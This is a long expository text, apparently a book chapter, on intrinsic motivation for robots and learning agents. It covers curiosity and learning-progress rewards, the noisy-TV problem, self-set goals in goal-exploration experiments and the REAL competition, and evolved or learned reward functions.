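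The designers supplied much of what made the sequence possible. The dog started with ready-made movements, and its sensors detected only the features of the mat that mattered for biting and hitting. If it had worked from raw camera images and controlled each motor separately, it would have had far more to explore, most of it useless.

*Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) describes a robot with the same motivation, placed among some things that could communicate with it and others that could not. The robot explored the silent objects first and then turned to communication, although it had no built-in preference for company. Communication was harder to predict than the silent objects, but the robot could still get better at predicting it, so it became interesting once those objects no longer were.

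### The noisy television

The television on the table comes from a problem that became famous in 2018. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents did surprisingly well in many of the games, partly because losing a life sends the player back to the start, which is familiar and so earns little reward. But the researchers also put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent took much longer to learn its way through the maze, because it could keep earning reward by standing in front of the television and changing to channels it couldn't predict.

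One earlier remedy was to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. As *CIG* (2026) explains, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module learns to infer the agent's action from two successive observations, and keeps only the features that help with this. The agent then ignores a television that plays by itself, but it can still be distracted if it has the remote control, because its actions change the channel. Another remedy is to train several predictors and reward the agent when they disagree. After enough random pictures, the predictors all predict the same average grey, but they still disagree about where the cube will go if they have seen only a few pushes.

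Learning progress should also be immune to noise, but it is difficult to measure because one random picture may happen to be closer to the robot's guess than the last, which looks like progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, deal with this by training a second network to predict how large an error the previous version of the predictor would have made on average. The reward is this expected error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. They tested the method on a simulated car in a valley and measured how much of the car's range of positions and speeds each method explored. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and produced random readings.

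| Reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt learning progress the least, but without noise it did clearly worse than the other two methods. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version may be luck, since each method had only five runs and the results for learning progress varied by about 15 points. A simulated maze with 2,176 places provides somewhat stronger evidence. Over ten runs, the agent using learning progress visited the most places in both noisy versions and came a close second in the version without noise.

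Bhaskara and Wang instead reward the gap between the current error and the level at which the error will eventually settle. Suppose the errors for the cube and the bell will settle at 0.1 and the error for the television at 0.9. The robot then earns 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for the cube in the three rounds, and nothing for the bell or the television. This reward depends on how much is left to learn, whereas learning progress depends on how fast the robot is learning. The difference matters when learning starts slowly. If the robot needs a thousand pushes before it gets any better at spinning the cube, a reward for progress will make it give up, but a reward for what is left to learn will keep it going.

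The robot doesn't know in advance the level at which its prediction error will settle, so Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate it. They argue that judging how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it, and the second network did learn faster in their tests, which used a small, deliberately simple grid world. A large part of the problem remains for robots with cameras. According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), nobody has yet found a way to learn a compressed description of the world in which an agent can look for surprises without noise misleading it.

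### An alarm that may never ring

A reward can also fail when the agent maximises it perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show this with an imaginary machine in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* The machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When starting the machine, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the machine never reveals this, but pressing buttons makes the display show digits and colours, partly at random. The agent already knows the odds of what the display will show, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

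Inspection is the better way to explore. An agent that inspects can still simulate whatever the display would have shown, because it knows the odds. If it plays instead, it can't work out what inspection would have revealed, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent. Yet several intrinsic rewards favour playing. A reward for rarely seen observations favours it in any run of at least 64 steps, because a blank display soon becomes familiar. A reward for surprise favours it because the digits and colours stay unpredictable, and a reward for empowerment favours it because the buttons keep working.

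Information gain is more reliable. Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly better explorer always has higher total information gain if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each some probability, and later gains count as much as earlier ones. Some versions of information gain still fail on the paper's alarm example, which has infinitely many possible delays. Information gain also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to track how likely every hypothesis is, which becomes very difficult with camera images.

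### The dark room

Some theories of the brain seem to imply the opposite of curiosity. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued that living things act to minimise surprise in the long run. The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the creature's model of the world assigns to o. An obvious objection is that such a creature would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The table robot could do the equivalent by covering its camera and keeping still. Its prediction error might then be 0.02, lower than for the bell, the cube or the television.

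Friston replied in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), a discussion with Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark. He argued that animals have evolved to expect to be warm and fed, so they would find it very surprising to starve in a dark room. An engineer could give the robot a similar expectation by fixing the probability of a charged battery at 0.99 and of a flat one at 0.01. A flat battery would then have a surprise of about 6.6 bits and a charged one almost none, so the robot would have a reason to uncover its camera and look for the charger.

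This gets the robot out of the room, but only because p(o) is no longer an ordinary forecast. A robot that learned only from experience should come to expect a flat battery after a month with one. To keep it looking for the charger, the engineer has to stop it from learning that. The fixed probabilities therefore work as a given preference for charged batteries. They don't make the robot curious, since it could go back to the dark as soon as it had charged. Later versions of the theory add a term for expected information gain, which gives the agent a reason to explore.

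A robot that seeks learning progress has no reason to stay in the dark. Its prediction error there is 0.02 now and will be 0.02 tomorrow, so the dark offers no more learning progress than the television does.

### Playful machines

Ralf Der and Georg Martius wanted robots to become active without choosing what to explore at all. Their book *The Playful Machine* (2012) describes robots whose controllers change slightly at every moment, according to a rule that involves neither rewards for finishing anything nor a list of objects. With a single sensor, the rule reduces the quantity

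E = (ξ/L)²

where ξ is the error in predicting the next sensor reading, and L is how strongly a small change in the current reading affects the next one through the robot's own movements.

A robot at rest is easy to predict but hardly responds to anything, so its prediction error ξ and its responsiveness L are both small. With ξ = 0.05 and L = 0.1, E is 0.25. If the robot moves smoothly, ξ might rise to 0.2 and L to 1, which lowers E to 0.04. If it thrashes about, with ξ = 0.9 and L = 1.5, E rises to 0.36. The rule therefore pushes the robot away from both stillness and chaos. In Der and Martius's simulations, spherical robots started to roll and snake-like ones to coil and writhe, in ways that depended on their bodies and surroundings.

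Under such a rule, the table robot might start rocking the cube back and forth, although it has no concept of a cube and no plan to rock it. This is a good way to find out what a body can do because the designer doesn't have to specify any movements in advance. But the basic method doesn't store what it finds, and the controller keeps changing, so the robot can drift out of a graceful movement and be unable to return to it. By choosing the quantity that the robot reduces, Der and Martius also chose a preference for movements that are both responsive and predictable.

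### Children, adults and agents in the same world

It is hard to find out which of these rewards, if any, resembles human curiosity. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let people and artificial agents explore Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults. They showed participants how the controller worked, gave them no goal or score, and let them play for up to 20 minutes. Children took more than 1,300 actions on average, and adults more than 2,700.

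The researchers scored exploration mainly by how many of the game's milestones a player reached, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They also calculated each player's empowerment and information gain, using the number of times the player had tried each action in each state as a stand-in for knowledge. Finally, they calculated entropy, H = −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time the player spent in state s. Entropy is high when a player spreads their time over many states.

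Adults who scored higher on any of the three measures also tended to reach more milestones. Among children, this was true of entropy and empowerment but not of information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try many actions that have no effect, which counts as gathering information but doesn't get them further in the game. The link between information gain and milestones in adults may be fragile, since the study's 2025 preprint reported no consistent link for either group.

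These correlations don't show that people seek entropy or empowerment. The researchers described each state partly by what the player was carrying, so anyone who makes a pickaxe reaches a new state and probably raises their entropy. They also added up empowerment over all states, which favours players who have progressed far enough to try things in many of them. Some of the correlation with milestones is therefore built into the measures. A better test would offer people a choice between, say, a new place and more control over a familiar one.

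The researchers also trained artificial agents, 13 with each kind of reward, for a million steps. Agents rewarded for information gain did about as well as the children but covered less of the map. Agents rewarded for entropy did worse. Adults explored further than both kinds of agent, but they had the advantage of knowing what an axe is for, and about half had played Minecraft.

Strangely, the agents rewarded for entropy ended up with less entropy than the other trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues think this is because the reward and their own measure of entropy were based on different features of the game. The reward depended on everything in view, including the exact arrangement of the trees, whereas the researchers' measure included only what the player was facing, what they were carrying and whether their health or supplies had just improved. An agent could therefore keep earning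 reward from varied scenery that the researchers didn't count, much as it could from the noisy television.

The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often ("I need meat!") reached more milestones per game, with a correlation of 0.80. With so few children, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95. Stating goals may help children explore, or keener children may both explore more and talk more about their goals.

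### What a robot gains from a preference for learning

Every reward in this section is a given preference, since somebody has to choose whether to reward error or progress, or knowledge or influence. But these preferences are about the robot's own learning, experience or influence rather than any particular outcome.

A reward for learning progress is useful to a designer who doesn't know what the robot will find. Suppose the owner replaces the cube with a ball. A robot rewarded only for putting the cube on the television now has nothing to do. A robot rewarded for learning progress starts learning about the ball, then perhaps learns to roll it into the bell, and moves on when it has mastered that. This single preference produces a series of interests that nobody had to write down, and researchers can use it to let a robot choose skills to practise as well as objects to watch.

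The robot may also spend a week getting steadily better at predicting how shadows move across the table, which is useless to everyone. The designer can influence what the robot learns by changing how it measures its prediction errors. If every pixel in the camera image counts equally, a large shadow will affect the measured error more than a small key, even though the owner would much rather the robot learned about keys.

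## How can a robot set itself goals and practise them?

A robot can predict the effects of its pushes very well and still be able to produce few results on purpose. Many different movements usually have the same result, so a robot that explores by trying movements may learn ten ways to push a ball forward before it learns to push one in ten directions. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, use this example to argue that a robot should choose a result first and then look for a movement that produces it. Researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it generates its own goals, chooses among them and practises them.

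To set itself a goal, a robot has to represent something that isn't currently happening. In Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* (2016), researchers behind the European project GOAL-Robots define a goal as an internal representation that an agent can call up when the thing itself is absent, and that then helps to direct its attention, actions and learning. The robot at the table would have such a goal if it could represent the cube in the far corner while the cube was still in the middle, and then work toward putting it there.

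### The autotelic loop

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe a general version of the method. The robot repeats these steps:

1. Represent possible goals. Each goal g is a way of scoring an attempt, and the set of goals the robot can represent is its goal space.
2. Choose a goal from that space.
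3. Try it, using a policy that takes the goal as an input. A simple policy finds the past attempt whose result was closest to the goal and repeats it with small random changes.
4. Score the attempt.
5. Learn from the result, for other goals as well as the chosen one.
6. Update the choice of goals, so that the robot spends its time where practice seems to help.

In the simplest case the score is

f_g(τ) = −‖φ(τ) − g‖

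where τ is the record of the attempt, φ(τ) is whatever the robot measures about it, and g is the target. If φ is the place where the cube stops, the score is minus the distance by which the cube missed. The best possible score is 0.

The loop is efficient because the robot also learns about goals it wasn't pursuing. Suppose it tries to push the cube 30 cm to the right, and the cube goes 10 cm to the left instead. The attempt scores −40 for the chosen goal but a perfect 0 for the goal "10 cm to the left", so the robot can store it as a solution to that goal. Even a robot whose early attempts nearly all fail can therefore learn from each one. This works only if the robot can calculate the score for any goal by itself. If the owner has to judge every attempt, the robot can't go back over its failures to find out what else they achieved.

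Goals can be more complicated than target positions. Forestier and colleagues give the example of making a ball follow a target without going too near the walls, while using as little energy as possible. They don't assume that every goal is achievable, and the robot doesn't know at first which ones are.

### One round of choosing

Baranes and Oudeyer let the robot choose by competence progress, which applies the idea of learning progress to success at goals instead of accuracy of predictions. They divide the goal space into regions and look at the last few attempts in each, a number they call ζ. The interest of a region is

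interest = |total score of the older half − total score of the newer half| / ζ

In 70% of choices, the robot picks a region with probability proportional to the region's interest minus the lowest interest of any region. In 20%, it picks any goal at random. In the remaining 10%, it again picks a region by interest, then aims near the goal it has performed worst on in that region.

Suppose the table robot has three regions of equal size, each containing one kind of goal, and looks at its last four attempts in each. To keep the numbers simple, an attempt scores 1 if it succeeds completely and 0 if it fails completely.

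| Goal | Last four scores | Interest | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube in the far corner | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.15 | 10/15 |
| Bell rung with the cube | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.05 | 4/15 |
| Plain picture on the television | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/15 |

For the corner, the older scores add up to 0.3 and the newer ones to 0.9, so its interest is 0.6/4 = 0.15. The corner has three quarters of the total interest. Since 80% of choices depend on interest and the other 20% are spread evenly, its chance of being chosen is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 10/15. The television gets only its share of the random choices.

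The robot picks the corner and scores 0.5 again. Its last four scores there are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and the interest falls to 0.1. The chance of picking the corner drops to 9/15, and the chance of picking the bell rises to 5/15. If the corner scores stay at 0.5, the robot will soon spend most of its time on the bell.

Interest also rises when scores fall, because the formula uses only the size of the change. If a joint breaks and the robot starts missing the bell, it will go back and practise ringing it, which seems sensible.

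### Arms, legs and a fishing rod

Baranes and Oudeyer tested this method on three simulated robots. One was an arm with up to 30 joints, which chose places to put its hand. They compared it with an arm that chose places at random and with others that explored movements instead of places. After each period of exploration, they tested how close each arm could get to 100 places it had not chosen itself.

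When the arm could reach nearly every place in its goal space, both ways of choosing goals beat both ways of choosing movements, and competence progress did best. When the goal space was more than nine times larger than the reachable area, an arm with 7 joints often did worse with random goals than with random movements, because it kept trying to reach places it couldn't. Choosing goals by competence progress avoided most of this wasted effort, because the arm doesn't get better at reaching impossible goals.

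The second robot had four legs and chose where to walk and which way to face. With competence progress, it moved up to 7.5 units sideways, compared with about 2.5 for the robots that explored movements. The third cast a fishing line, which is hard to model because it is flexible. The robot learned to drop the float over more of the water than random casting did.

The method worked in goal spaces up to about 100 times the area the arm could reach, but in larger ones it did worse than random movement. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still had to set at least rough limits on the goal space.

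They also tried a real arm with 8 joints and cheap motors that were off by about 20% on each movement. An overhead camera covered more than three times the area the arm could reach, and any point in view could be a goal. After 57 goals, the arm was choosing mostly reachable places. This suggests the method can work on noisy hardware, but they didn't run the other methods on the real arm for comparison.

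### A humanoid and its joysticks

Forestier and colleagues' experiment better tests whether self-set goals help a real robot. They put a humanoid torso in front of two joysticks, which it could push with its left arm. The left joystick did nothing, and the right one controlled a second, smaller robot that could knock a tennis ball around an arena. The ball's movement could turn on lights and make sounds. The humanoid also had information about several objects it couldn't affect, including two toy robots that moved about at random.

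The humanoid had a separate goal space for each object, and nobody told it that a joystick was a tool. It chose an object by competence progress, then picked a random path for that object to follow. The researchers divided each object's possible positions into cells and measured the percentage of cells the object visited. The table gives the median percentage over several runs.

| Object | Random movements | Goals for the ball only | Random choice of object | Choice by progress | Order set by hand |
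|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Second robot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The robots that practised only with the ball were no better at moving it than robots that moved at random. This is the same problem of deception as in the mazes. A robot that doesn't know about joysticks has almost no chance of moving the ball, so it has nothing to learn from. Forestier and colleagues traced the successful robots' route. About 2.9% of random movements hit the left joystick. Practising with the left joystick led to the right one in 3.3% of attempts, and practising with the right joystick moved the second robot in 23%.

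Choosing by competence progress helped, but even robots that chose objects at random did far better than those that only moved at random. The way the designers divided up the goals probably mattered more. In a version where each goal covered all the objects at once, such as one joystick going left while the ball rolled right and the lights came on, the robots explored almost nothing except the movements of their own hand. Robots that practised in an order set by an engineer who knew the right one did about as well as robots that chose for themselves, so the benefit of competence progress was mostly that the engineer didn't have to work out the order.

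How a robot varies its past attempts also matters. In a simulated version with a stick and a toy, Forestier and colleagues had the arm repeat the part of a movement that came before the object started to move, and change only what came after. The arm then moved the stick in 95% of the attempts where that was its goal, compared with 7% when it varied the whole movement, because a small change at the start is enough to make it miss the stick.

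### Tests on tasks the robot has never seen

A robot might learn to achieve many of its own goals and still be useless to anyone else. The GOAL-Robots project planned to test for this by showing a robot a tidy arrangement of objects, letting a person mix them up, and asking the robot to put them back. The project led to the REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) competition, in which a simulated robot goes through the intrinsic and extrinsic phases described earlier.

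Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues (2020) report in *REAL-2019* that 75 people or teams signed up for the first edition of the competition and 6 reached the final. It was very hard because competitors had to deal at once with several problems that researchers usually study separately, such as exploring, recognising objects and learning new skills without losing old ones.

The robot is an arm with a gripper, in front of a table with a shelf. It has up to three objects, a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle, and about 20.8 hours of simulated time to play with them. It then gets 50 tasks. In each, it sees a picture of how the objects should be arranged and has 50 seconds to arrange them. Each object scores

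e^(−cd)

where d is its distance from the right place and c is set so that a miss of 10 cm scores 0.25. An object in exactly the right place scores 1, and every further 5 cm halves the score.

One competition entry listed on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* page scored 0.235 overall. It scored 0.352 when the objects belonged on the table, 0.330 when the shelf was also involved, and only 0.021 when the objects could be in any orientation and touch one another.

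Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-X*, later tested their own systems on a version with a single object, in which the highest possible score is 1. Their robot recorded what the scene looked like before and after each movement. When it got a task, it looked for a chain of recorded movements leading from the current scene to the one in the picture. Two scenes rarely match exactly, so it first required a close match, then loosened that requirement until it found a chain.

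| What the robot could use | Random actions | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Object's position and a ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.216 |
| Camera images and a ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.234 |
| Camera images and direct control of each joint | 0.038 | 0.149 |

The best score, 0.234, is what a robot would get if it left the object about 10.5 cm from the right place every time. That is clearly better than chance, but not accurate enough for tidying up. Working from images didn't lower the scores, but controlling each joint did, because a robot that bends its joints at random rarely touches anything. Even with the ready-made push, a robot acting at random hit the object only about one time in six. With two objects, one of the systems that used images scored 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions.

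These results are limited evidence about self-set goals, because the robots didn't practise goals during the free phase. They moved at random or, in the more curious version, picked movements that seemed likely to change something. The curious version scored 0.234 rather than 0.222 with the ready-made push, and 0.149 rather than 0.139 with joint control, but these gains are small enough to be luck. Most of the improvement over chance came from making good use of fairly aimless experience.

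### How far behind are real robots?

These experiments don't give a single figure for the gap between real and simulated robots, because their tasks differ. The closest comparison comes from Forestier and colleagues, who used the same general method on both. Their simulated arm moved a stick to 61% of the cells in its space, while their real humanoid moved its joysticks to around 20%. This gap may have little to do with the hardware, because a stick and a joystick are quite different objects.

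The time practice takes is a clearer disadvantage. In an early version of the experiment, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) needed about ten hours for the real robot to make 5,000 attempts, or roughly seven seconds each. In one of the simulated worlds, a version of Minecraft, agents acting at random never moved a cart in 800,000 episodes, though the goal-setting agents learned to push it. At seven seconds each, 800,000 attempts would take a real robot more than two months.

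The real humanoid also had more help than the simulated robot in REAL. It used sensors and a tracking camera to locate each object. Most of the objects went back to their starting positions after every attempt, whereas in REAL they stay where they fall. A household robot that knocks a can under the sofa will need someone to fetch it, or will have to learn to fetch it itself.

### Where goal spaces come from

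In the simplest case, a designer defines the goal space by hand. Baranes and Oudeyer chose as goals the positions of a hand, a walking robot and a fishing float. Forestier and colleagues supplied the list of objects and the mathematical operations for turning measurements into goals, though they note that a robot could in principle learn those operations.

A robot can also learn a goal space from images, and REAL-X does something close to this. It first removes the parts of the picture that rarely change, on the assumption that the robot's goals should involve only things it can affect. Then it trains a neural network to compress what remains of each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from that list. Similar scenes tend to get similar numbers, so the robot can use a list as a goal and measure how close it has come. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated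 Goal Exploration* (2018) proposes learning goal spaces partly by observing another agent. A robot that had watched its owner stack cubes might then be able to aim for a stack before it had ever built one.

Language is a third source of goals. A phrase such as "put the cube on the television" describes a goal without specifying every detail of the scene, and its words can be recombined to describe many others. The robot still needs a way to tell whether it has achieved the goal.

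### What a robot can never want

Even an infinite goal space can leave out most outcomes. Suppose φ, like the description of behaviour in the novelty search example, records only where the cube stops. The robot can then choose any of the infinitely many points on the table as a goal for the cube, but it can't choose ringing the bell as a goal. If two attempts, τ₁ and τ₂, leave the cube in the same place but the bell rings only in τ₁, then φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂), so f_g(τ₁) = f_g(τ₂) for every goal g. Because no goal ranks τ₁ above τ₂, the robot may ring the bell many times by accident but will never try to.

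Learned spaces have the same limit, but it is harder to see. If a lamp stays still throughout the free phase, REAL-X will treat it as background and remove it from the pictures. The robot then can't set moving the lamp as a goal, even if a firm push would have moved it.

Adding more features doesn't fully solve the problem, because a robot can also get lost in a goal space that is too large, as the simulated arm did. A designer has to leave room for goals that nobody has thought of without including too many that are impossible or pointless. A robot could extend its own goal space as it gathers data, and the general method of Forestier and colleagues includes a step for this. But the extensions would depend on what the robot had noticed so far and on the rule for adding new features.

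### Goals in a world of living patterns

Goal-setting agents don't need a body. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, present an agent called CARL that acts on Lenia, a simulated world made of a grid of cells. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1 and repeatedly adjusts it according to a weighted sum u of the values around it. The change is proportional to

φ(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)²/2σ²) − 1

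Here φ is a growth rule, not the robot's measurements. The cell grows fastest when u equals μ and shrinks when u is far from μ. With suitable settings, the rule produces compact patterns called solitons, which hold together and can move across the grid.

Solitons are difficult to control. A patch of random changes can turn one around, dissolve it, make it grow until it fills the grid, or transform it into a new stable pattern. CARL picks a goal at the start of each episode. At every step it observes the grid, slightly raises or lowers the values of some cells in one area, and gets a reward that depends on the goal. Earlier methods mostly set a starting pattern and let it run, whereas CARL can make corrections along the way.

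Cvjetko and colleagues report that CARL creates stable solitons under many different growth rules, and does so more often than simpler methods. It can also steer existing solitons with only a few interventions. People can guide a soliton through a maze by telling CARL which direction to take, and the trained agent works out which cells to change. This is a practical advantage of giving the policy its goal as an input, since the same policy can then pursue goals set by the agent or by a person.

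### Mastered goals as building blocks

Goals get harder to reach as they require more actions. If the table robot has four possible pushes and a goal takes twelve of them in the right order, a random sequence of twelve pushes has about one chance in 17 million (4¹²) of reaching it. If the robot has mastered ten skills of four pushes each, and three of those skills in the right order reach the goal, a random sequence of three skills has one chance in 1,000.

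*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that turns goals into skills. A language model reads a description of the situation and picks a smaller goal that should help with the current one. A much smaller neural network then carries out that goal one action at a time. When the two together achieve a complicated goal, the small network trains on the whole sequence of actions until it can achieve that goal without the language model's guidance. The language model can then use that goal as a single step toward a harder one.

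A third component estimates how likely the small network is to succeed at each goal from the current situation. If the estimate for collecting wood is 0.9, that goal appears among the language model's options 90% of the time. Every goal has at least a small chance of appearing, because the agent can't improve at a skill it never tries.

Carta and colleagues tested HERAKLES in Crafter, the game Lidayan and colleagues used in their study. HERAKLES had 17 goals and 250,000 steps of practice, and it chose what to practise by expected learning progress. Other methods learned faster at first but got stuck once they had mastered the easy goals. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs. BOSS also combines skills with a language model, but it starts with skills learned from demonstrations. In POAD, the language model picks every action itself.

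| Goal | HERAKLES | BOSS | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Collect 4 woods (new) | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Make a wood pickaxe | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Make a wood sword (new) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The strongest result is for collecting four pieces of wood, which none of the agents had practised. HERAKLES could repeat a skill it already had, while POAD seems to have had no such skill. POAD did much better than HERAKLES on the pickaxe, which all the agents had practised. HERAKLES's lead over BOSS on the sword may be luck, because its success rate there varied by 0.37 between runs.

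Carta and colleagues gave HERAKLES its list of goals. They suggest combining HERAKLES with programs that generate new goals, often by using a language model.

### Are the goals really the robot's own?

One objection to every system in this section is that the designers supply the goal space and the rule for choosing from it, so the robot's "new" goals were available from the beginning. On this view, an autotelic robot is an optimiser that chooses from a large set of goals but does not invent any.

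Defenders of these methods can reply that the menu of goals may have no practical limit if goals can combine. Suppose a robot understands ten verbs, twenty objects and twenty places. It can form 4,000 goals such as "slide the cube to the bell". Joining two of them with "then" gives 16 million goals, and joining three gives 64 billion. At seven seconds per attempt, trying each two-part goal once would take more than three years, and trying each three-part goal once would take about 14,000 years. No designer could read through such a list or decide in advance which goals on it the robot should take up. People also make new plans mostly from familiar words and actions.

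This is a good answer to the complaint that the designer already chose the robot's goals, since the designer supplied only the language for describing goals and didn't choose each one. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the space of possible goals leaves things out, because the 64 billion goals concern only twenty objects. A robot with no word for shadows won't set itself a goal about them, however many sentences it can form.

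The reply also depends on the robot being able to score any goal it comes up with. It can score "slide the cube to the bell" by measuring the distance between the two. A robot with a richer vocabulary could also form the goal "make the table look cheerful", but to practise that, it would need some standard for what looks cheerful. A larger space of goals also doesn't change the rule for choosing among them. A robot that picks goals by competence progress will drop a routine once it stops getting better at it, even if no person has ever thought of that routine.

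## How might a robot's underlying preferences change?

A robot's preference for getting better at things can stay the same through thousands of new goals. People's underlying preferences seem to change. The man who joined a choir because a friend needed a lift would probably keep singing if the friend moved away.

His case suggests that we can tell a new preference from a new goal by asking whether the agent would still pursue the thing if it no longer served the old preference. Suppose the robot at the table prefers a charged battery, and its owner charges it whenever it rings the bell. The robot will soon ring the bell often. If the owner stops responding and the robot stops ringing the bell, ringing was only a means to a charged battery. If the robot keeps ringing it, it may have acquired a new preference.

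The owner shouldn't judge too soon, because an agent can go on pursuing something out of habit. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish primary rewards, which are built in, from secondary rewards, which are things the agent has learned to value because they predict primary ones. Their agents use a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each action it updates the estimate:

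new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate and γ is the weight given to later rewards. Suppose the robot's estimate for ringing the bell is 1 and α is 0.1. If ringing no longer earns a reward or leads to one, each ring lowers the estimate by a tenth. It falls to about 0.35 after 10 rings and below 0.01 after 44. A robot that is still ringing after a thousand probably values the bell for its own sake, though an engineer would have to check whether it had done so from the start.

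### Preferences that evolve

Evolution can change what a population prefers without changing any individual's preferences. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, gave each simulated agent two inherited neural networks. One chose actions, and the other trained the first by evaluating the results. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, explain that the evaluating network received signals for the agent's health and energy, which also determined whether the agent died or reproduced. An agent that inherited bad evaluations would learn the wrong things and tend to leave fewer descendants.

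Batali and Grundy gave their agents information that was harder to interpret. In some simulated worlds, the agents evolved fairly accurate evaluations of what helped them reproduce, but with systematic distortions that often improved the agents' behaviour.

Singh and colleagues' experiments show how a distorted preference can help. They separate an agent's reward from its fitness, which is the designer's measure of how well its whole life went. The best reward function is

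r* = arg max_r E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r, F is the fitness measure, and E averages over the environments the agent might be born into. Nothing in this definition requires r* to resemble F.

In one experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

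| State of the agent | Fitness | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gets a slightly better reward if it isn't thirsty, although its fitness is the same. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. When the penalty was too large, agents spent their time drinking and ate too little.

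An agent with unlimited time could learn to drink only as a means to eating, but a short-lived agent learns faster if drinking has some immediate value. More generally, Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a designer can sometimes get better results from a limited agent by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

The agent's liking for water passes the test. If somebody removed all the food, drinking would no longer improve the agent's fitness, but the agent would still have a reason to keep returning to the water, because −0.01 is better than −0.05.

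Singh and colleagues ran something close to this test in a second experiment, in which an agent had to open a closed box and eat the food inside at once, before it escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box slightly rewarding to a hungry agent, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When food arrived, the agent was ready to eat it almost immediately, whereas agents with fitness-based rewards still had to learn to get food from boxes.

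This looks like play, and Singh and colleagues compare it to intrinsic motivation in animals. But they let rewards depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes, so their search could not have found a liking for anything else. Each agent also kept the same reward function from birth to death. The search changed the reward function it passed on to later agents, guided by a fitness measure that the researchers supplied.

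Researchers don't always have to write down a fitness measure for rewards to evolve. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) instead uses a simulation in which agents are born and die according to rules the researchers chose. Scarcer food that periodically moved led to smaller rewards for movement, while too much food stopped evolution. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food.

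### Rewards that are learned

An engineer who doesn't want to test thousands of reward functions one by one can have a neural network learn one. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, combine two kinds of learning. An agent starts life with a random policy and learns to maximise a reward that the network computes from everything that has happened to the agent so far. A second process gradually adjusts the network's parameters η to maximise

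J(η) = E[Σ_t γᵗ rₜ₊₁]

This sum covers the rewards the agent gets from the task, not from the network, over its whole life. The average is over random starting policies and tasks. When the agent dies, the next one inherits only the reward network and has to learn everything else again.

In one task, the agent had 200 attempts to reach an invisible goal, which stayed in one place throughout the agent's life but moved between lives. Without being programmed to value novelty, the network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going back to it. An ordinary novelty bonus also helped agents explore, but it kept distracting them after they had found the goal.

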